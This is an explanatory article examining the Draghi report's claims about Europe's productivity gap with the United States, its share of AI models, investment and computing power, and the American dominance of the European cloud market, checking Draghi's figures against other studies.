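# Mario Draghi's 2024 report on Europe's lag in AI, cloud and digital technology

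## The report and its claim that Europe missed the digital revolution

Mario Draghi's *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), better known as the Draghi report, examines why the European Union's economy grows more slowly than that of the United States and what the EU could do about it. Draghi ran the European Central Bank from 2011 to 2019 and was prime minister of Italy from 2021 to 2022. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, asked him for the report in September 2023, according to the Commission's page on it, and he presented it on 9 September 2024.

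The report has two volumes. Part A is a short strategy, which the Brussels think tank CEPS counts at 65 pages. Part B is a long sector-by-sector analysis and contains most of the sources.

Draghi argues that European industry is caught in a "middle technology trap", a term he took from earlier research. In the early 2000s, car and drug makers spent the most on research in the United States, and car makers spent the most in Europe. Two decades later, the top three American spenders are all technology companies, while car makers still dominate the European top three. European money therefore keeps going into mature technologies, where breakthroughs are rare, and companies spend less on research. In 2021 they spent about half as much as American companies relative to GDP, a shortfall of some €270 billion. Few new companies grow big enough to change what the continent produces, productivity rises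 slowly, and the cycle repeats.

Draghi thinks Europe is running short of workers and can no longer live with slow productivity growth. In the projections he uses, the EU workforce will be shrinking by close to 2 million people a year by 2040. If labour productivity kept growing at its average rate since 2015, 0.7% a year, that would be just enough to keep GDP constant until 2050.

Draghi treats AI as both a second chance and a threat. He fears that Europe will fall behind in AI as it did with the internet. He points to the American lead in foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. He also points out that three American hyperscalers, or very large cloud companies, dominate the cloud market: Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Many European unicorns (start-ups that came to be worth over USD 1 billion), he adds, have moved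 their headquarters abroad.

Some other terms need fixing, since a few of them have near neighbours:

- Labour productivity is economic output per hour worked or per worker. The two can move differently, so it matters which one a figure uses.
- The ICT sector is the manufacture of computers and electronics plus information and communication services. This is what Draghi measures when he writes "tech" in his productivity comparison.
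- A notable model is an AI model that the research group Epoch AI lists as significant. Stanford University's AI Index counts these, and they are not the same thing as foundation models.
- Infrastructure services and platform services are two layers of cloud computing: rented computing and storage, and the ready-made software tools that sit on top.
- A scale-up is a young company past the start-up stage that is growing fast.
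- Venture capital is investment in young, risky companies in exchange for shares.

By July 2026, the EU had fully carried out 15.7% of the report's 383 recommendations, or 41.3% counting partial progress, according to the European Policy Innovation Council. Institut Montaigne, working from its own list of 567, arrived at 30%. Colliander (2026) reported both tallies in *Två år efter Draghirapporten*.

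### Taking the ICT sector out

Draghi's central claim, in the foreword to Part A, is that Europe largely missed the digital revolution and that the productivity gap with the United States is "largely explained by the tech sector".

By Draghi's figures, EU labour productivity rose from 22% of the American level in 1945 to 95% in 1995, and has since fallen below 80%. The series measures output per hour up to 2022 and comes from a long-run dataset by the economists Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat, with eleven older member states representing the EU. A fall from 95% to 80% over 27 years means that European productivity grew about 0.6 percentage points a year more slowly than American productivity.

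Draghi's evidence that technology explains Europe's slower productivity growth is in Box 2 of Part A. He uses industry-level growth in output per hour worked from 2000 to 2019 for the United States and the ten EU countries (Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden) for which EU KLEMS, a database of productivity by industry, has data. When he removes the ICT sector from both sides, productivity grows at 0.8% a year in the United States and 0.6% in the ten EU countries.

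Over 19 years, growth of 0.8% a year compounds to about 16%, and 0.6% to about 12%. So if an hour of work outside the ICT sector had produced the same amount in the US and Europe in 2000, the American hour would have produced almost 4% more by 2019. A loss of that size would lower Europe's 95% to 91% or 92%, well above 80%. This estimate is rough, because the 95% is for 1995 and covers the whole economy, but it suggests that little of the decline remains once the ICT sector is excluded.

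Draghi then argues that the true gap is close to zero. Productivity in the full EU of 27 countries grew 0.2 to 0.3 points a year faster than in his sample of ten, and adding that to 0.6% brings Europe level with the United States or slightly past it.

This is the weakest step in the box. All ten countries in the sample joined the EU before 2004, so the missing seventeen include all the newer, mostly poorer members. Daniel Gros, an economist at Bocconi University, warns about this kind of comparison in *Is Draghi Right?* (2025), by Kirkegaard, Gros and colleagues. Countries that started much poorer were bound to grow faster than mature economies, and their growth raises the EU average. Poland catching up with Germany is poor evidence that German companies kept pace with American ones. A smaller problem is that Draghi gives the 0.2 to 0.3 points as a difference in overall productivity growth,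 and adding it to a figure that excludes the ICT sector assumes that the extra growth happened outside that sector. The unadjusted gap of 0.2 points is safer to use and is still small.

The small gap that remains when ICT is excluded proves less than the foreword suggests. Removing the fastest-growing sector from any economy lowers growth, most of all where that sector is largest and growing fastest, so the gap was certain to narrow somewhat. The size of the narrowing shows where the American lead arose, but not why Europe's ICT sector is smaller and slower-growing. Heavy regulation, a fragmented market or a long-standing focus on the car industry would all result in the same 0.2-point gap. The calculation also starts in 2000, although Draghi dates the divergence to the mid-1990s.

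Box 2 is also hard to reconcile with the other half of Draghi's diagnosis. He argues that Europe failed both to produce enough technology companies and to spread digital technology through the rest of the economy. If the second failure were large, one would expect the rest of the European economy to lag far behind its American counterpart. It lags by 0.2 points, and from 2013 to 2019 it grew faster.

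He answers that the figure for the remaining sectors averages American leads in some with European leads in others. American finance and professional services had high productivity growth, which he credits to the spread of ICT through them. A calculation that removes only the ICT sector misses those gains, so Box 2 may understate what technology did for the United States. Europe did better in transport equipment, agriculture, and wholesale and retail trade, where shops were taking up online sales and stock systems that American companies had adopted a decade earlier. This account is reasonable, but it means that the near-parity in Box 2 comes partly from a one-time catch-up in retail.

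### Other ways of splitting the gap

The closest thing to independent confirmation is Banque de France's *Revisiting the European performance gap vis a vis the United States* (2025), which gives each French industry the productivity growth of its American counterpart from 2000 to 2019 and measures how much faster France as a whole would have grown. Computing and electrical equipment, communications, and IT together account for 68% of the difference in hourly productivity growth, which the bank's economists call consistent with Draghi. The next largest contributors are wholesale and retail trade and administrative support, where the economists attribute American gains to heavier use of IT. In this comparison, the United States pulled ahead of France in retail trade, which Draghi lists among Europe's successes. France may differ from the ten-country average, but the conflict suggests that the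 productivity comparison outside the ICT sector is less settled than Box 2 implies.

Jonathan Haskel, a British economist, got a quite different result from related data. In *How much would European productivity growth rise* (2024), he compared the United States with nine large EU countries from 1997 to 2019, and defined the ICT sector as Draghi does.

| | US share of output | US productivity growth per year | EU share of output | EU productivity growth per year |
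|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICT manufacturing | 3% | 12.90% | 2% | 6.43% |
| ICT services | 10% | 4.88% | 7% | 3.08% |
| Everything else | 87% | 1.91% | 91% | 1.02% |
| Whole economy | 100% | 2.51% | 100% | 1.25% |

Outside the ICT sector, the growth gap in these figures is 0.9 percentage points a year, compared with 0.2 in Box 2. When growth rates are weighted by share of output, the ICT sector accounts for about two-fifths of the overall gap here and the rest of the economy for about three-fifths.

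Haskel also estimates that if Europe had America's mix of industries but kept its own growth rate in each, about 25% of the gap would close. Recalculating from the rounded figures in the table gives closer to 10%. On either estimate, most of the gap comes from slower growth within the same sectors, so having too few technology companies and too many car makers cannot be the main cause.

The three extra years at the start of Haskel's period cannot explain why Haskel and Draghi differ so much. American growth outside ICT would have had to run at nearly 9% a year from 1997 to 2000 to lift the average from 0.8% to 1.91%, and it did not. The two calculations must differ in what they count, perhaps in which parts of the economy they cover or in how they treat spending on things like software and research, but Haskel does not explain the difference. Until someone does, the claim that Europe kept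 level outside technology deserves less confidence than the claim that the ICT sector contributed a lot.

Dupont and Pollack-Joyce give a still lower figure in Encompass' *AI can still be a headwind for the EU economy* (2026). They estimate that the 13 American technology giants account for only around a fifth of the labour productivity gap, and conclude that how an economy uses a technology matters much more than who creates it. They concede that national accounts do not allow an exact comparison. Their estimate and the French 68% can both be true, because theirs covers only 13 companies and the ICT sector has many more. But it does count against a popular reading of Draghi that Europe's problem is the lack of its own Google.

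### Living standards, jobs and investment

Gros accepts that European productivity has done badly, but concludes that, for the most part, Europeans have not become worse off relative to Americans.

Most of the gap in GDP growth between the United States and the euro area reflects faster growth in the American working-age population. From 1999 to 2021 real GDP grew by 2.12% a year in the United States and 1.29% in the euro area, while the working-age population grew by 0.68% and 0.05% a year respectively. Subtracting population growth from GDP growth leaves annual growth in output per working-age person of 1.44% in the United States and 1.24% in the euro area. Gros uses the euro area because he locates the growth problem in its mature economies, so the result does not depend on catch-up growth in Poland or Romania.

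Europe's output per person of working age nearly kept up with that of the United States, even as its productivity fell behind, because more Europeans went to work. Employment in the euro area rose by almost 15 million between 2000 and 2021, or about 11%, and most of the new workers were women. The United States added just under 10 million, or 7%. Productivity, measured as output per employed person, grew by less than 1% a year in the euro area and close to 2% in the United States. Gros adds that output per hour might show a somewhat smaller difference.

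His figures weaken Draghi's case on living standards, but the productivity gap remains and even looks rather large. They also give Draghi a reason to worry about the future, because Europe can't repeat the gains from bringing more women and over-55s into work, and its workforce is about to shrink.

Gros and Draghi also appear to disagree about whether the gap in GDP per person has grown. According to Gros, GDP per person in the euro area rose from about 70% of the American level to over 73%, adjusted for purchasing power. According to Draghi, the EU's shortfall grew from 31% in 2002 to 34%. Much of the difference probably comes from how they adjust for prices. Gros compares the two economies at each year's purchasing power, while Draghi's chart holds prices constant, and the two methods can give increasingly different results over twenty years. The choice of method matters even more for total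 GDP. In 2023 the EU's was 30% below that of the United States at 2015 prices and 12% below at purchasing power. Draghi admits in a footnote that such gaps are "only indicative", because the adjustments for prices are imperfect.

Draghi also writes that real disposable income per person has grown almost twice as much in the United States as in the EU since 2000. This is hard to reconcile with Gros's conclusion that European living standards have held up, and neither writer explains how both could be true.

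Gros is closer to Draghi on investment than he first appears. The euro area and the United States invested similar shares of GDP over the first two decades of the euro, so a general shortage of capital is unlikely to be the cause. But about 18% of American investment goes into information and communication technology (ICT), against about 10% in the EU. Investment also yields less in the EU, where the return, measured as extra output, is 6% to 7%, compared with 9% to 10% in the United States. Draghi likewise finds the shortfall concentrated in ICT equipment, software, databases and intellectual property. Economists at OFCE, a research centre at Sciences Po in Paris, traced the divergence between 2000 and 2019 mainly to hourly productivity, and linked it to less ICT equipment and fewer intangible assets such as software. Gros disputes the point about intangibles because he finds European investment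 in them not noticeably weaker.

France puts 17% of its investment into ICT, nearly the American share, while Germany puts in less than 7%. Yet the Banque de France economists found that two-thirds of the French gap is in the industries that make and sell the technology. France's high ICT investment did not give it a technology industry like America's. This supports Draghi's view that producing technology is important, and suggests that raising the ICT share alone may not achieve much.

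### The gap since 2019

All of these breakdowns by industry stop in 2019, and the gap has grown since. The Atlantic Council's *To bridge the transatlantic productivity divide, Europe needs structural reforms—and AI* puts EU labour productivity growth at 1.0% a year from 2010 to 2019 and 0.4% since then, while American growth has risen to 2.4% in the past two years. In the Financial Times in September 2026, Draghi cited an estimate that the gap between the euro area and the United States grew from 9 dollars per hour worked in 2018 to 21 dollars in 2025, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Draghi: puntare su AI per stimolare crescita* (2026). Inflation alone widens a gap measured in dollars, but a 30% rise in prices would have taken 9 dollars only to about 12. Most of the increase therefore needs another explanation, either a real divergence or a change in the exchange rate behind the estimate.

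He also now puts more emphasis on widespread adoption of AI, which he calls perhaps the most promising route to European growth. He cites scenarios from the European Central Bank in which fast adoption adds 0.3 to 0.4 points a year to total factor productivity, the part of growth that added labour and capital do not explain. Europe's total factor productivity has barely moved since 2022. Other economists gave the spread of technology similar weight that summer. *Rewiring Europe's Productivity Framework* (2026), a paper from the Productivity Institute in Manchester, treats innovation and diffusion as parts of the same problem. An analysis at the central bank's forum in Sintra, which Ribeiro (2026) covered in *Inovação e IA são insuficientes para inverter declínio da produtividade europeia*, listed weak diffusion alongside regulatory barriers and a lack of intangible assets. Gains of 0.3 to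 0.4 points would be worth having, but they would make up for only about half of the 0.6 points a year by which Europe fell behind between 1995 and 2022, and only if American companies gained nothing from AI in the meantime.

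## Europe's share of AI models, investment and computing power

Draghi's best-known figure on AI is that around 70% of foundation models since 2017 come from the United States. Kroet (2024) quoted it in *With AI, EU has opportunity to capitalise on digital, says Draghi* on the day Draghi presented the report. Part B of *The future of European competitiveness* gives the exact shares as 73% for the United States and 15% for China. Draghi concludes from these figures that Europe risks depending totally on models designed abroad, first for general purposes and then in industries such as cars, banking and health care.

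### Where the 73% comes from

Draghi's endnote cites a January 2023 German feasibility study, Fraunhofer IAIS's *Große KI-Modelle für Deutschland*, for both percentages. The German economics ministry commissioned the study and the German AI Association led it. The association was campaigning for a German computing centre to train large models, a project called LEAM, so it had an interest in showing that Europe was behind.

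The researchers took the foundation models from a dataset of machine learning systems that Jaime Sevilla and colleagues had published in 2022, and added recent releases. They started from 2017, the year of the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. This gave them 125 models. The percentages correspond to about 91 models from the United States, 19 from China and 15 from everywhere else, which includes Israel, Russia and South Korea as well as the EU. Each model accounts for 0.8 percentage points, so a few doubtful classifications would not change the overall picture.

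Neither Draghi nor the chapter he relies on gives a share for the EU. Fraunhofer's magazine has put Europe's share at less than 2%. If that refers to the same 125 models, Europe had two at most, but Fraunhofer IAIS names three: Luminous, from the Heidelberg company Aleph Alpha; GPT-SW3, from Sweden; and BLOOM, which a collective of over 250 institutions trained on a French supercomputer. The magazine may have treated BLOOM as international, or GPT-SW3 may not have been among the 125. It is safe to say only that Europe had between a couple of models and 15.

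A bigger limit is that the count stops around the end of 2022, so it was well out of date when Draghi used it in September 2024. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), which uses a different tracker, lists 149 foundation models released in 2023 alone, more than the German researchers found in the whole period their count covers.

It also gives every model the same weight, whatever its size or use, which probably makes Europe look stronger than it is. Models from Germany and other EU countries tended to be smaller and need less computing power, with BLOOM as the exception. The German researchers found that every breakthrough model came from the United States or China. The three European models above improved on existing designs, and their makers finished them 15 to 24 months after OpenAI released GPT-3. A count weighted by importance would have supported Draghi's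 point more strongly than the 73% does.

### Newer counts

Newer figures usually come from Stanford's AI Index, which counts notable models that Epoch AI selects by hand. In 2023 the United States had 61 notable models, the EU 21 and China 15. With Britain's four, the European total was 25.

The EU was ahead of China in the latest data Draghi had. He cites the source of that data in the same endnote for the American share of about two-thirds, but does not mention the EU's 21 models.

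A year later the European number had fallen sharply. In a September 2025 speech, published as *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (2025), Draghi said the United States had produced 40 "large foundation models" the previous year, China 15 and the EU "just 3". The footnoted text of the speech, *High Level Conference*, cites the 2024 edition of the AI Index, but the numbers appear in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). They are counts of notable models, a category that includes narrow systems such as AlphaGeometry, which solves geometry problems.

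Draghi was right to attribute three models to the EU. Stanford's chart lists them under "Europe", which could include Britain, but all three are French. The Paris company Mistral almost certainly made all of them, since another chart lists three notable models from Mistral that year.

The figure has become less precise with repetition. Draghi used it again in Milan that December, and LaPresse's *EU risks stagnation if it does not bridge the gap* (2025) quotes him as referring to "major fundamental models". By January, the year was missing too. Batista Cabanas and Heinz (2026) wrote in *AI power play* that the United States "has produced 40 AI foundation models", China 15 and all of Europe three, as if these were all-time totals. Epoch AI's list had about 900 entries by then.

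Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and two from Europe. This time "Europe" includes Britain, which made one of the two. The EU's only model came from France.

| Period | What is counted | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | Foundation models | about 91 | about 19 | 15 at most |
| 2023 | Notable models | 61 | 15 | EU 21; with Britain 25 |
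| 2024, as first published | Notable models | 40 | 15 | EU 3; Britain 0 |
| 2025 | Notable models | 50 | 30 | EU 1; Britain 1 |
| Cumulative to 2025 | AI models, broader count | 1,618 | 849 | Europe and Central Asia 666 |

The rows for single years are hard to compare because Epoch AI keeps adding older models. Stanford's chart of how developers release their models had 61 notable models for 2024 in the 2025 edition, and 98 for the same year in the next edition. The Next Web (2026) reported that China's count doubled from 15 to 30 between 2024 and 2025, but it compared an old edition with a new one. Stanford's own comparison, based on the updated list, shows that releases fell in every major area in 2025. If so, China must have had more than 30 notable models in 2024, and the "15" in Draghi's speech was less than half the true number. Europe's count of three may also have risen.

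The EU's count for 2025 is so small that one more French release would double it. Stanford also warns that Epoch AI may miss models from countries that get less coverage. The German study and the AI Index draw on related data, because Sevilla went on to co-found Epoch AI, so their counts are less independent than they look.

Still, the American lead in every row is too large for any plausible correction to remove. China's lead over Europe has been less steady. In 2023 the EU and Britain together passed China for the first time since 2019, but China was far ahead again in 2024 and 2025.

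The last row comes from MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), which reproduces a broader Epoch AI count from the same Stanford report. Europe and Central Asia have about 18% of the models in that count, against 44% for the United States and 23% for China. The region is much larger than the EU, so the 18% is not an estimate of the EU's share. The count suggests that Europeans build many AI models but very few that Epoch AI considers significant, which fits the German finding that European models were smaller and followed American designs. Draghi is right about the frontier, but the figure of "just 3" does not mean that Europe hardly makes AI.

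### Dependence and use

Foreign models are less of a threat if European companies can download them and run them on their own machines. Of the 149 foundation models in Stanford's 2023 count, 98 were open in this sense. Fraunhofer IAIS also expected existing types of model to become easier to copy as computing power grew.

Two later developments count against this reassurance. Developers now offer many of the leading models only through their own servers, which was the most common arrangement in 2025, applying to 45 of 95 notable models. Europe has also lost ground in open models. According to Science|Business' *State of AI 2025*, Chinese open models, above all Alibaba's Qwen, have become the world's usual choice and have overtaken Mistral's. A European company can run a Chinese model to avoid depending on an American supplier, but this is probably not the solution Draghi has in mind.

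Using AI may matter more for productivity than producing it. Draghi reported in 2024 that 11% of EU companies had adopted AI, citing a 2023 European Commission report. In his speech a year later, he cited a range of 13% to 21% for small and medium-sized companies from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Large companies generally adopt such technology sooner, so the fact that smaller companies now exceed the earlier figure for all companies points to a real increase. He also cited a European Investment Bank finding that European companies take up advanced technologies at close to the American pace, though from a lower base.

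Only around 10% of European manufacturing companies used AI in 2024, although European companies hold more than half the world market in industrial automation. Draghi called AI applications for particular industries "even more critical than raw supercomputing power". If he is right, manufacturers' low use of AI should concern Europeans more than the count of three models.

### Investment

Draghi puts venture capital investment in AI in 2023 at USD 8 billion in the EU, 68 billion in the United States and 15 billion in China, but gives no source for these figures. The American figure is close to the USD 67.2 billion of private investment reported in Stanford HAI's *Inside the New AI Index*. Stanford also found that American investment was nearly nine times China's, which implies a bit under USD 8 billion for China, about half of Draghi's figure. Private investment and venture capital are different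 categories, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But if Stanford is closer to the truth, the EU and China were about level in 2023.

Draghi adds that 61% of the funding for the world's top AI start-ups goes to American companies, 17% to Chinese ones and 6% to companies in the EU, leaving 16% for other countries. Andrea Renda and Pierre-Alexandre Balland published these figures in a 2023 paper for CEPS. Among these start-ups, American companies receive about ten times as much funding as EU ones, close to the ratio of 8.5 to one in the venture capital figures.

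Later data show the same ratio. Between 2020 and 2025, the United States put 34% of its €1.33 trillion in venture capital into AI, or about €452 billion, while Europe put in 18% of its €252 billion, or about €45 billion, according to the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy*. If Europe had also put in 34%, it would have invested €86 billion in AI, still less than a fifth of the American total. Most of the gap in AI funding therefore exists because Europe invests less venture capital overall. Europe's AI share has been catching up, and had reached 27% by the time of the Commission's study.

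In absolute terms, the United States has pulled much further ahead. *Can EU's €200B InvestAI Initiative Close Europe's AI Gap*, in Communications of the ACM, cites AI Index figures that put private AI investment in 2024 at USD 109.1 billion in the United States, USD 9.3 billion in China and USD 4.5 billion in Britain. European investment had grown by 60% since 2023, slightly faster than American investment but from a far smaller base. In 2025, American investment reached USD 285.9 billion and Chinese investment USD 12.4 billion. Science|Business reports that the EU has overtaken China in private AI investment.

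China made 30 notable models in 2025 and the EU made one, although China attracted less private investment than the EU and less than a twentieth of America's. A shortage of private capital therefore does not easily explain why Europe makes so few models. Part of the explanation is that the investment figures leave out a lot of Chinese money. Alibaba alone made 11 notable models in 2025, and a company of its size can pay for training out of its own revenue. According to Fraunhofer IAIS, the Chinese state provided much of the funding for the Beijing laboratory that made the country's first big breakthrough. Draghi attributes the American lead to the hyperscalers as well as to venture capital. Europe has no technology company comparable to Alibaba or Google that can fund this work internally, so its model makers rely on outside investors far more than the leading Chinese ones do.

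Draghi named two such companies in 2024, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and wrote that they needed large investment to compete. Aleph Alpha shows how small the European efforts were. In early 2023 it had a team of 50 and had raised €28 million, which Fraunhofer IAIS described as a record sum from leading German and European investors. The company said its largest model had twice as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as OpenAI's best offering. Stanford's counts from Epoch AI's list include no German models for 2024 or 2025, and therefore none from Aleph Alpha.

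Mistral, a French AI company, has done better. ASML, the Dutch manufacturer of chipmaking machines, invested in it in 2025, which Draghi called a promising signal. Mistral remains the main European company in Epoch AI's counts of notable models, but France's total fell from three in 2024 to one in 2025, so Mistral had at most one that year.

### Computing power

Draghi's 2024 report described the EU's public supercomputers as a unique advantage for AI and noted that the Commission was opening them to start-ups. Three of the world's ten fastest supercomputers were then in the EU: LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy and MareNostrum 5 in Spain. Germany has since launched JUPITER, the first in Europe to pass a quintillion operations per second (Eunews, 2025).

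The German study that supplied Draghi's 73% figure gives a much less hopeful assessment, finding that attempts to train foundation models on scientific supercomputers had only limited success. With good planning, a team can train a known type of model on one, as the BLOOM collective did. But inventing a new type takes many experiments, which require continuous use of a large machine, and scientific centres have to share theirs among many users. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, noted in October 2024 that the machines needed upgrading for AI and that the EU supercomputing programme's budget of €7 billion for 2021 to 2027 had not changed.

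These supercomputers are also a small part of the total. In his Financial Times article of September 2026, Draghi put Europe's share of the world's AI computing power at under 5%, against about 75% for the United States. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* gives 5%. *The Usage Paradox*, by the technology investor Prosus, gives under 5%, citing Epoch AI's data on clusters of AI chips. All three figures may well come from a single estimate, so their agreement adds little evidence that it is accurate.

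Europe has a larger share of the world's data centres, about 16% according to Prosus. Poland Insight's *Why Is Europe Losing the AI Race?* reports that China's operating data centres have a capacity of 4.5 gigawatts, about the same as the main European markets combined, and that the United States has around two-thirds of current and planned capacity worldwide. But most European data centres were not built for AI, and few have the computing power it requires. The 5% figure may even overstate Europe's position, because it counts all machines located in Europe, including any that American companies own.

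The EU plans to respond by building AI gigafactories, which are very large public-private computing centres. In February 2025 the Commission set aside €20 billion for four of them, according to Fortune (2025). By September the plan was for at least five, each with more than 100,000 advanced chips. Von der Leyen said proposals worth €230 billion had come in.

Five such sites would have about 500,000 chips. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used chip. If each new chip matched four H100s, the five gigafactories would add the equivalent of 2 million H100s, or about 12% of that total, and more than triple Europe's current capacity. But world capacity has been growing 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, the same 2 million would be less than 4% of the total after one year and about 1% after two. To keep its 5% share, Europe would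 need to expand its capacity just as fast.

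## Europe's share of the cloud market

Draghi writes that the EU cloud market is already "largely lost" to American companies, though he thinks Europe still has a chance in AI. According to Part B of his report, Amazon, Microsoft and Google account for 65% of the EU market. EU providers' share had fallen below 16% by 2021, and the largest of them, Deutsche Telekom, had 2%. Draghi puts the market at €87 billion in 2022 and expects it to reach €200 billion by 2028.

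These figures aren't all directly comparable. Draghi credits the market research company IDC for the shares and the data provider Statista for the market's size. The 16% share is for 2021, but he gives no year for the 65%. The two shares add up to 81%, which leaves about a fifth of the market unaccounted for.

### What counts as cloud, and what counts as European

The 16% and the 2% probably come from a different company, Synergy Research Group. Its *European Cloud Providers Double in Size but Lose Market Share* (2021) put European providers at "well under 16%", Deutsche Telekom at 2%, and the three American companies at 69% rather than 65%. Using only Synergy's figures reduces the unexplained share to around 15%, which Synergy attributes to smaller American and Asian providers. In mid-2024 the next three largest companies in the European market were Oracle, Salesforce and IBM, so the total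 American share is higher than the big three's.

Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers Continue to Grow but Still Lose Market Share* (2022) valued the European market at €10.4 billion in the second quarter of 2022, or about €42 billion a year. This covers infrastructure services, platform services and hosted private cloud (servers that a provider runs for a single customer). Draghi's €87 billion is about twice as much, presumably because Statista also includes finished software used over the internet, such as email and office programs. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), written for its proposed cloud law, gives a third figure for 2022, around €70 billion.

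Draghi applies the 65% to the €87 billion. That would give the three American companies nearly €57 billion, more than Synergy's estimate for the whole market. The 65% is believable for infrastructure and platform services, but not for everything that Statista seems to count. Adding finished software could raise or lower the European share. The German company SAP had almost half the market for travel and expense software in 2023, but companies from outside the EU dominate office software.

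Synergy's figures for Europe include Britain, one of the region's two largest cloud markets. Draghi presents the shares as describing the EU, where they may be somewhat different.

Resale makes Europe's share of the cloud market harder to measure. Draghi notes that most EU providers sell basic infrastructure and rely on hosting or reselling the hyperscalers' platform services. If a customer pays a European telecoms company €100 for a Microsoft service and the company passes €80 on to Microsoft, a statistician could record €100, €20 or nothing as European revenue. Bleu, a joint venture of the French companies Orange and Capgemini, sells Microsoft services, and Clarence in Luxembourg builds on Google's technology. If such companies count as European, the European share can rise while Europe relies on American technology as much as before.

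### A share that has stopped falling

Synergy Research Group has tracked the market for years, and its figures are the best available check on Draghi's. The releases in the table below range from *European Cloud Providers Struggle to Reverse Market Share Losses* (2021) to *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025).

| Release | Period | European providers | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | European providers in 2017, as given in that release |
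|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Third quarter of 2020 | under 16% | 66% | 26% |
| September 2021 | Second quarter of 2021 | well under 16% | 69% | 27% |
| September 2022 | Second quarter of 2022 | 13% | 72% | 27% |
| July 2025 | Mid-2025 | about 15% | 70% | 29% |

European providers' share has been roughly flat since 2022, despite the apparent increase from 13% to 15%. Synergy now gives 15% for 2022 as well, and it has raised its figure for 2017 from 27% to 29%, so it seems to have revised the whole series upwards by about two points. Both versions show the share falling by 14 points between 2017 and 2022, and most of that fall had happened by late 2020.

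Some later sources still describe a decline. EUISS (2025), the EU's institute for security studies, called the share of regional providers "small, and shrinking". The share has fallen since 2017, but not in the last few years. The European Commission wrote in June 2026 that the 15% share "shows no indication of change", but its figures are the same as Synergy's, so they do not independently confirm this. IE University (2026) puts the share of the three American companies at 65% to 70%, a range that includes both Draghi's figure and Synergy's.

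Draghi predicted in 2024 that the EU's competitive disadvantage in cloud would probably widen, but measured by market share, it had stopped widening in 2022. European providers have been growing about as fast as the market, which Synergy expected to expand by 24% in 2025.

The revenue gap between European and foreign providers has kept growing. The European market grew sixfold between 2017 and 2024, to €61 billion. Based on Synergy's market shares, European providers' revenue rose from about €3 billion to €9 billion, while foreign providers' revenue rose from about €7 billion to €52 billion. Even when European providers' share is flat, the market's rapid growth means that European companies and governments put more of their work on foreign systems every year.

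Europe also relies on the big three somewhat more than the world does overall. Draghi's Part A, as Kroet quoted it, gives them "over 65%" of both the European and world markets, but Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* puts them at 63% worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, seven points below its figure for Europe. The worldwide share is probably lower partly because China's six largest cloud providers are all Chinese.

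### Why European providers lost ground

Draghi's explanation starts with the heavy, continuous investment that data centres require. The more customers a cloud company has, the less each one costs to serve. It can then afford to offer more services, which attracts more customers and pays for more data centres. A smaller competitor falls behind at each step and ends up reselling the larger company's products. Draghi adds that energy and property, which are large operating costs, are much more expensive in Europe than in the United States or the Middle East.

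American providers were investing about €10 billion a quarter in Europe in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group, compared with €14 billion in a whole year in 2020–21. OVHcloud, the largest French provider, invested €361 million in its 2025 financial year, which is what the American providers spend in Europe in a little over three days.

The argument about costs is weaker. Bruegel's *Draghi disappoints on digital* (2024), published two days after Draghi's report, objects that American companies pay the same prices when they build in the EU. The Commission's data support this objection. Industrial electricity costs an average of €0.19 per kilowatt-hour in the EU and €0.09 in the United States, and energy makes up 40% to 50% of a data centre's operating costs. But American companies have built major operations in Ireland, where electricity costs almost €0.30, the highest price in the Commission's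 comparison and about three times the price in Finland.

High costs may still hurt small companies more than large ones. Amazon can offset an expensive site in Dublin with worldwide revenue, but OVHcloud makes 48% of its sales in France, and the German provider IONOS makes 56% in Germany. If small companies are hurt more, the underlying problem is scale, and energy prices make it worse. Draghi also blames differing national rules on public procurement, which raise costs for every provider but are easier for a large one to bear.

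Bruegel sees platform services as Europe's real weakness and says Draghi "eventually concedes" this. He does so at least partly in Part B, where he describes platform services as more profitable, harder to compete with and harder for customers to leave, and doubts that EU companies can afford to build a full range. OVHcloud and its French competitor Scaleway each offer about 80 services, while Amazon and Microsoft each offer over 200. The European Commission found that European providers cover the core services well. The gaps are mainly in tools for building AI, integrated data analysis, and "serverless" computing, where customers run code without managing machines.

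Most customers may not need the services that European providers lack. According to the Commission, EU companies mostly use the cloud for email, office software, file storage, databases and computing power, and few use a large part of any hyperscaler's catalogue. The Commission infers that European providers could meet much of the demand. This argument holds better for storage, databases and computing power than for email and office software, which the Commission wrongly classes as infrastructure services. They are finished software, and Europe's position in that market is weak.

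If European companies can supply those basics at similar quality, customers must be staying away for reasons other than the range of services. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, points to providers' fees for moving data out, technical barriers between systems, and companies using their strength in other software to favour their own cloud. Hyperscalers also give start-ups free credit. Google offers up to $200,000 over two years, and by the time it runs out, a start-up may have built everything on Google's tools. American providers also had an early advantage at home. The CIA gave Amazon a $600 million contract in 2013, when European demand for cloud services was only emerging.

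Nobody has worked out how much each of these causes contributed. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the Commission's impact assessments, gives three opinions in *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). It rejected the first draft of the assessment partly because the Commission had not sufficiently established the root causes of the industry's problems, and asked for a better analysis of the falling European share. It rejected the second draft mainly over vague measures and overestimated benefits, and approved the third.

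Bruegel also disputes Draghi's remedy. He wants small EU providers to merge, but that would not give them the software they lack. Bruegel would rather see European start-ups copy Snowflake and Palantir, American companies that sell data services on top of the hyperscalers' infrastructure. This could produce successful European companies at far lower cost. It would help growth more than independence, because American companies would still own the infrastructure.

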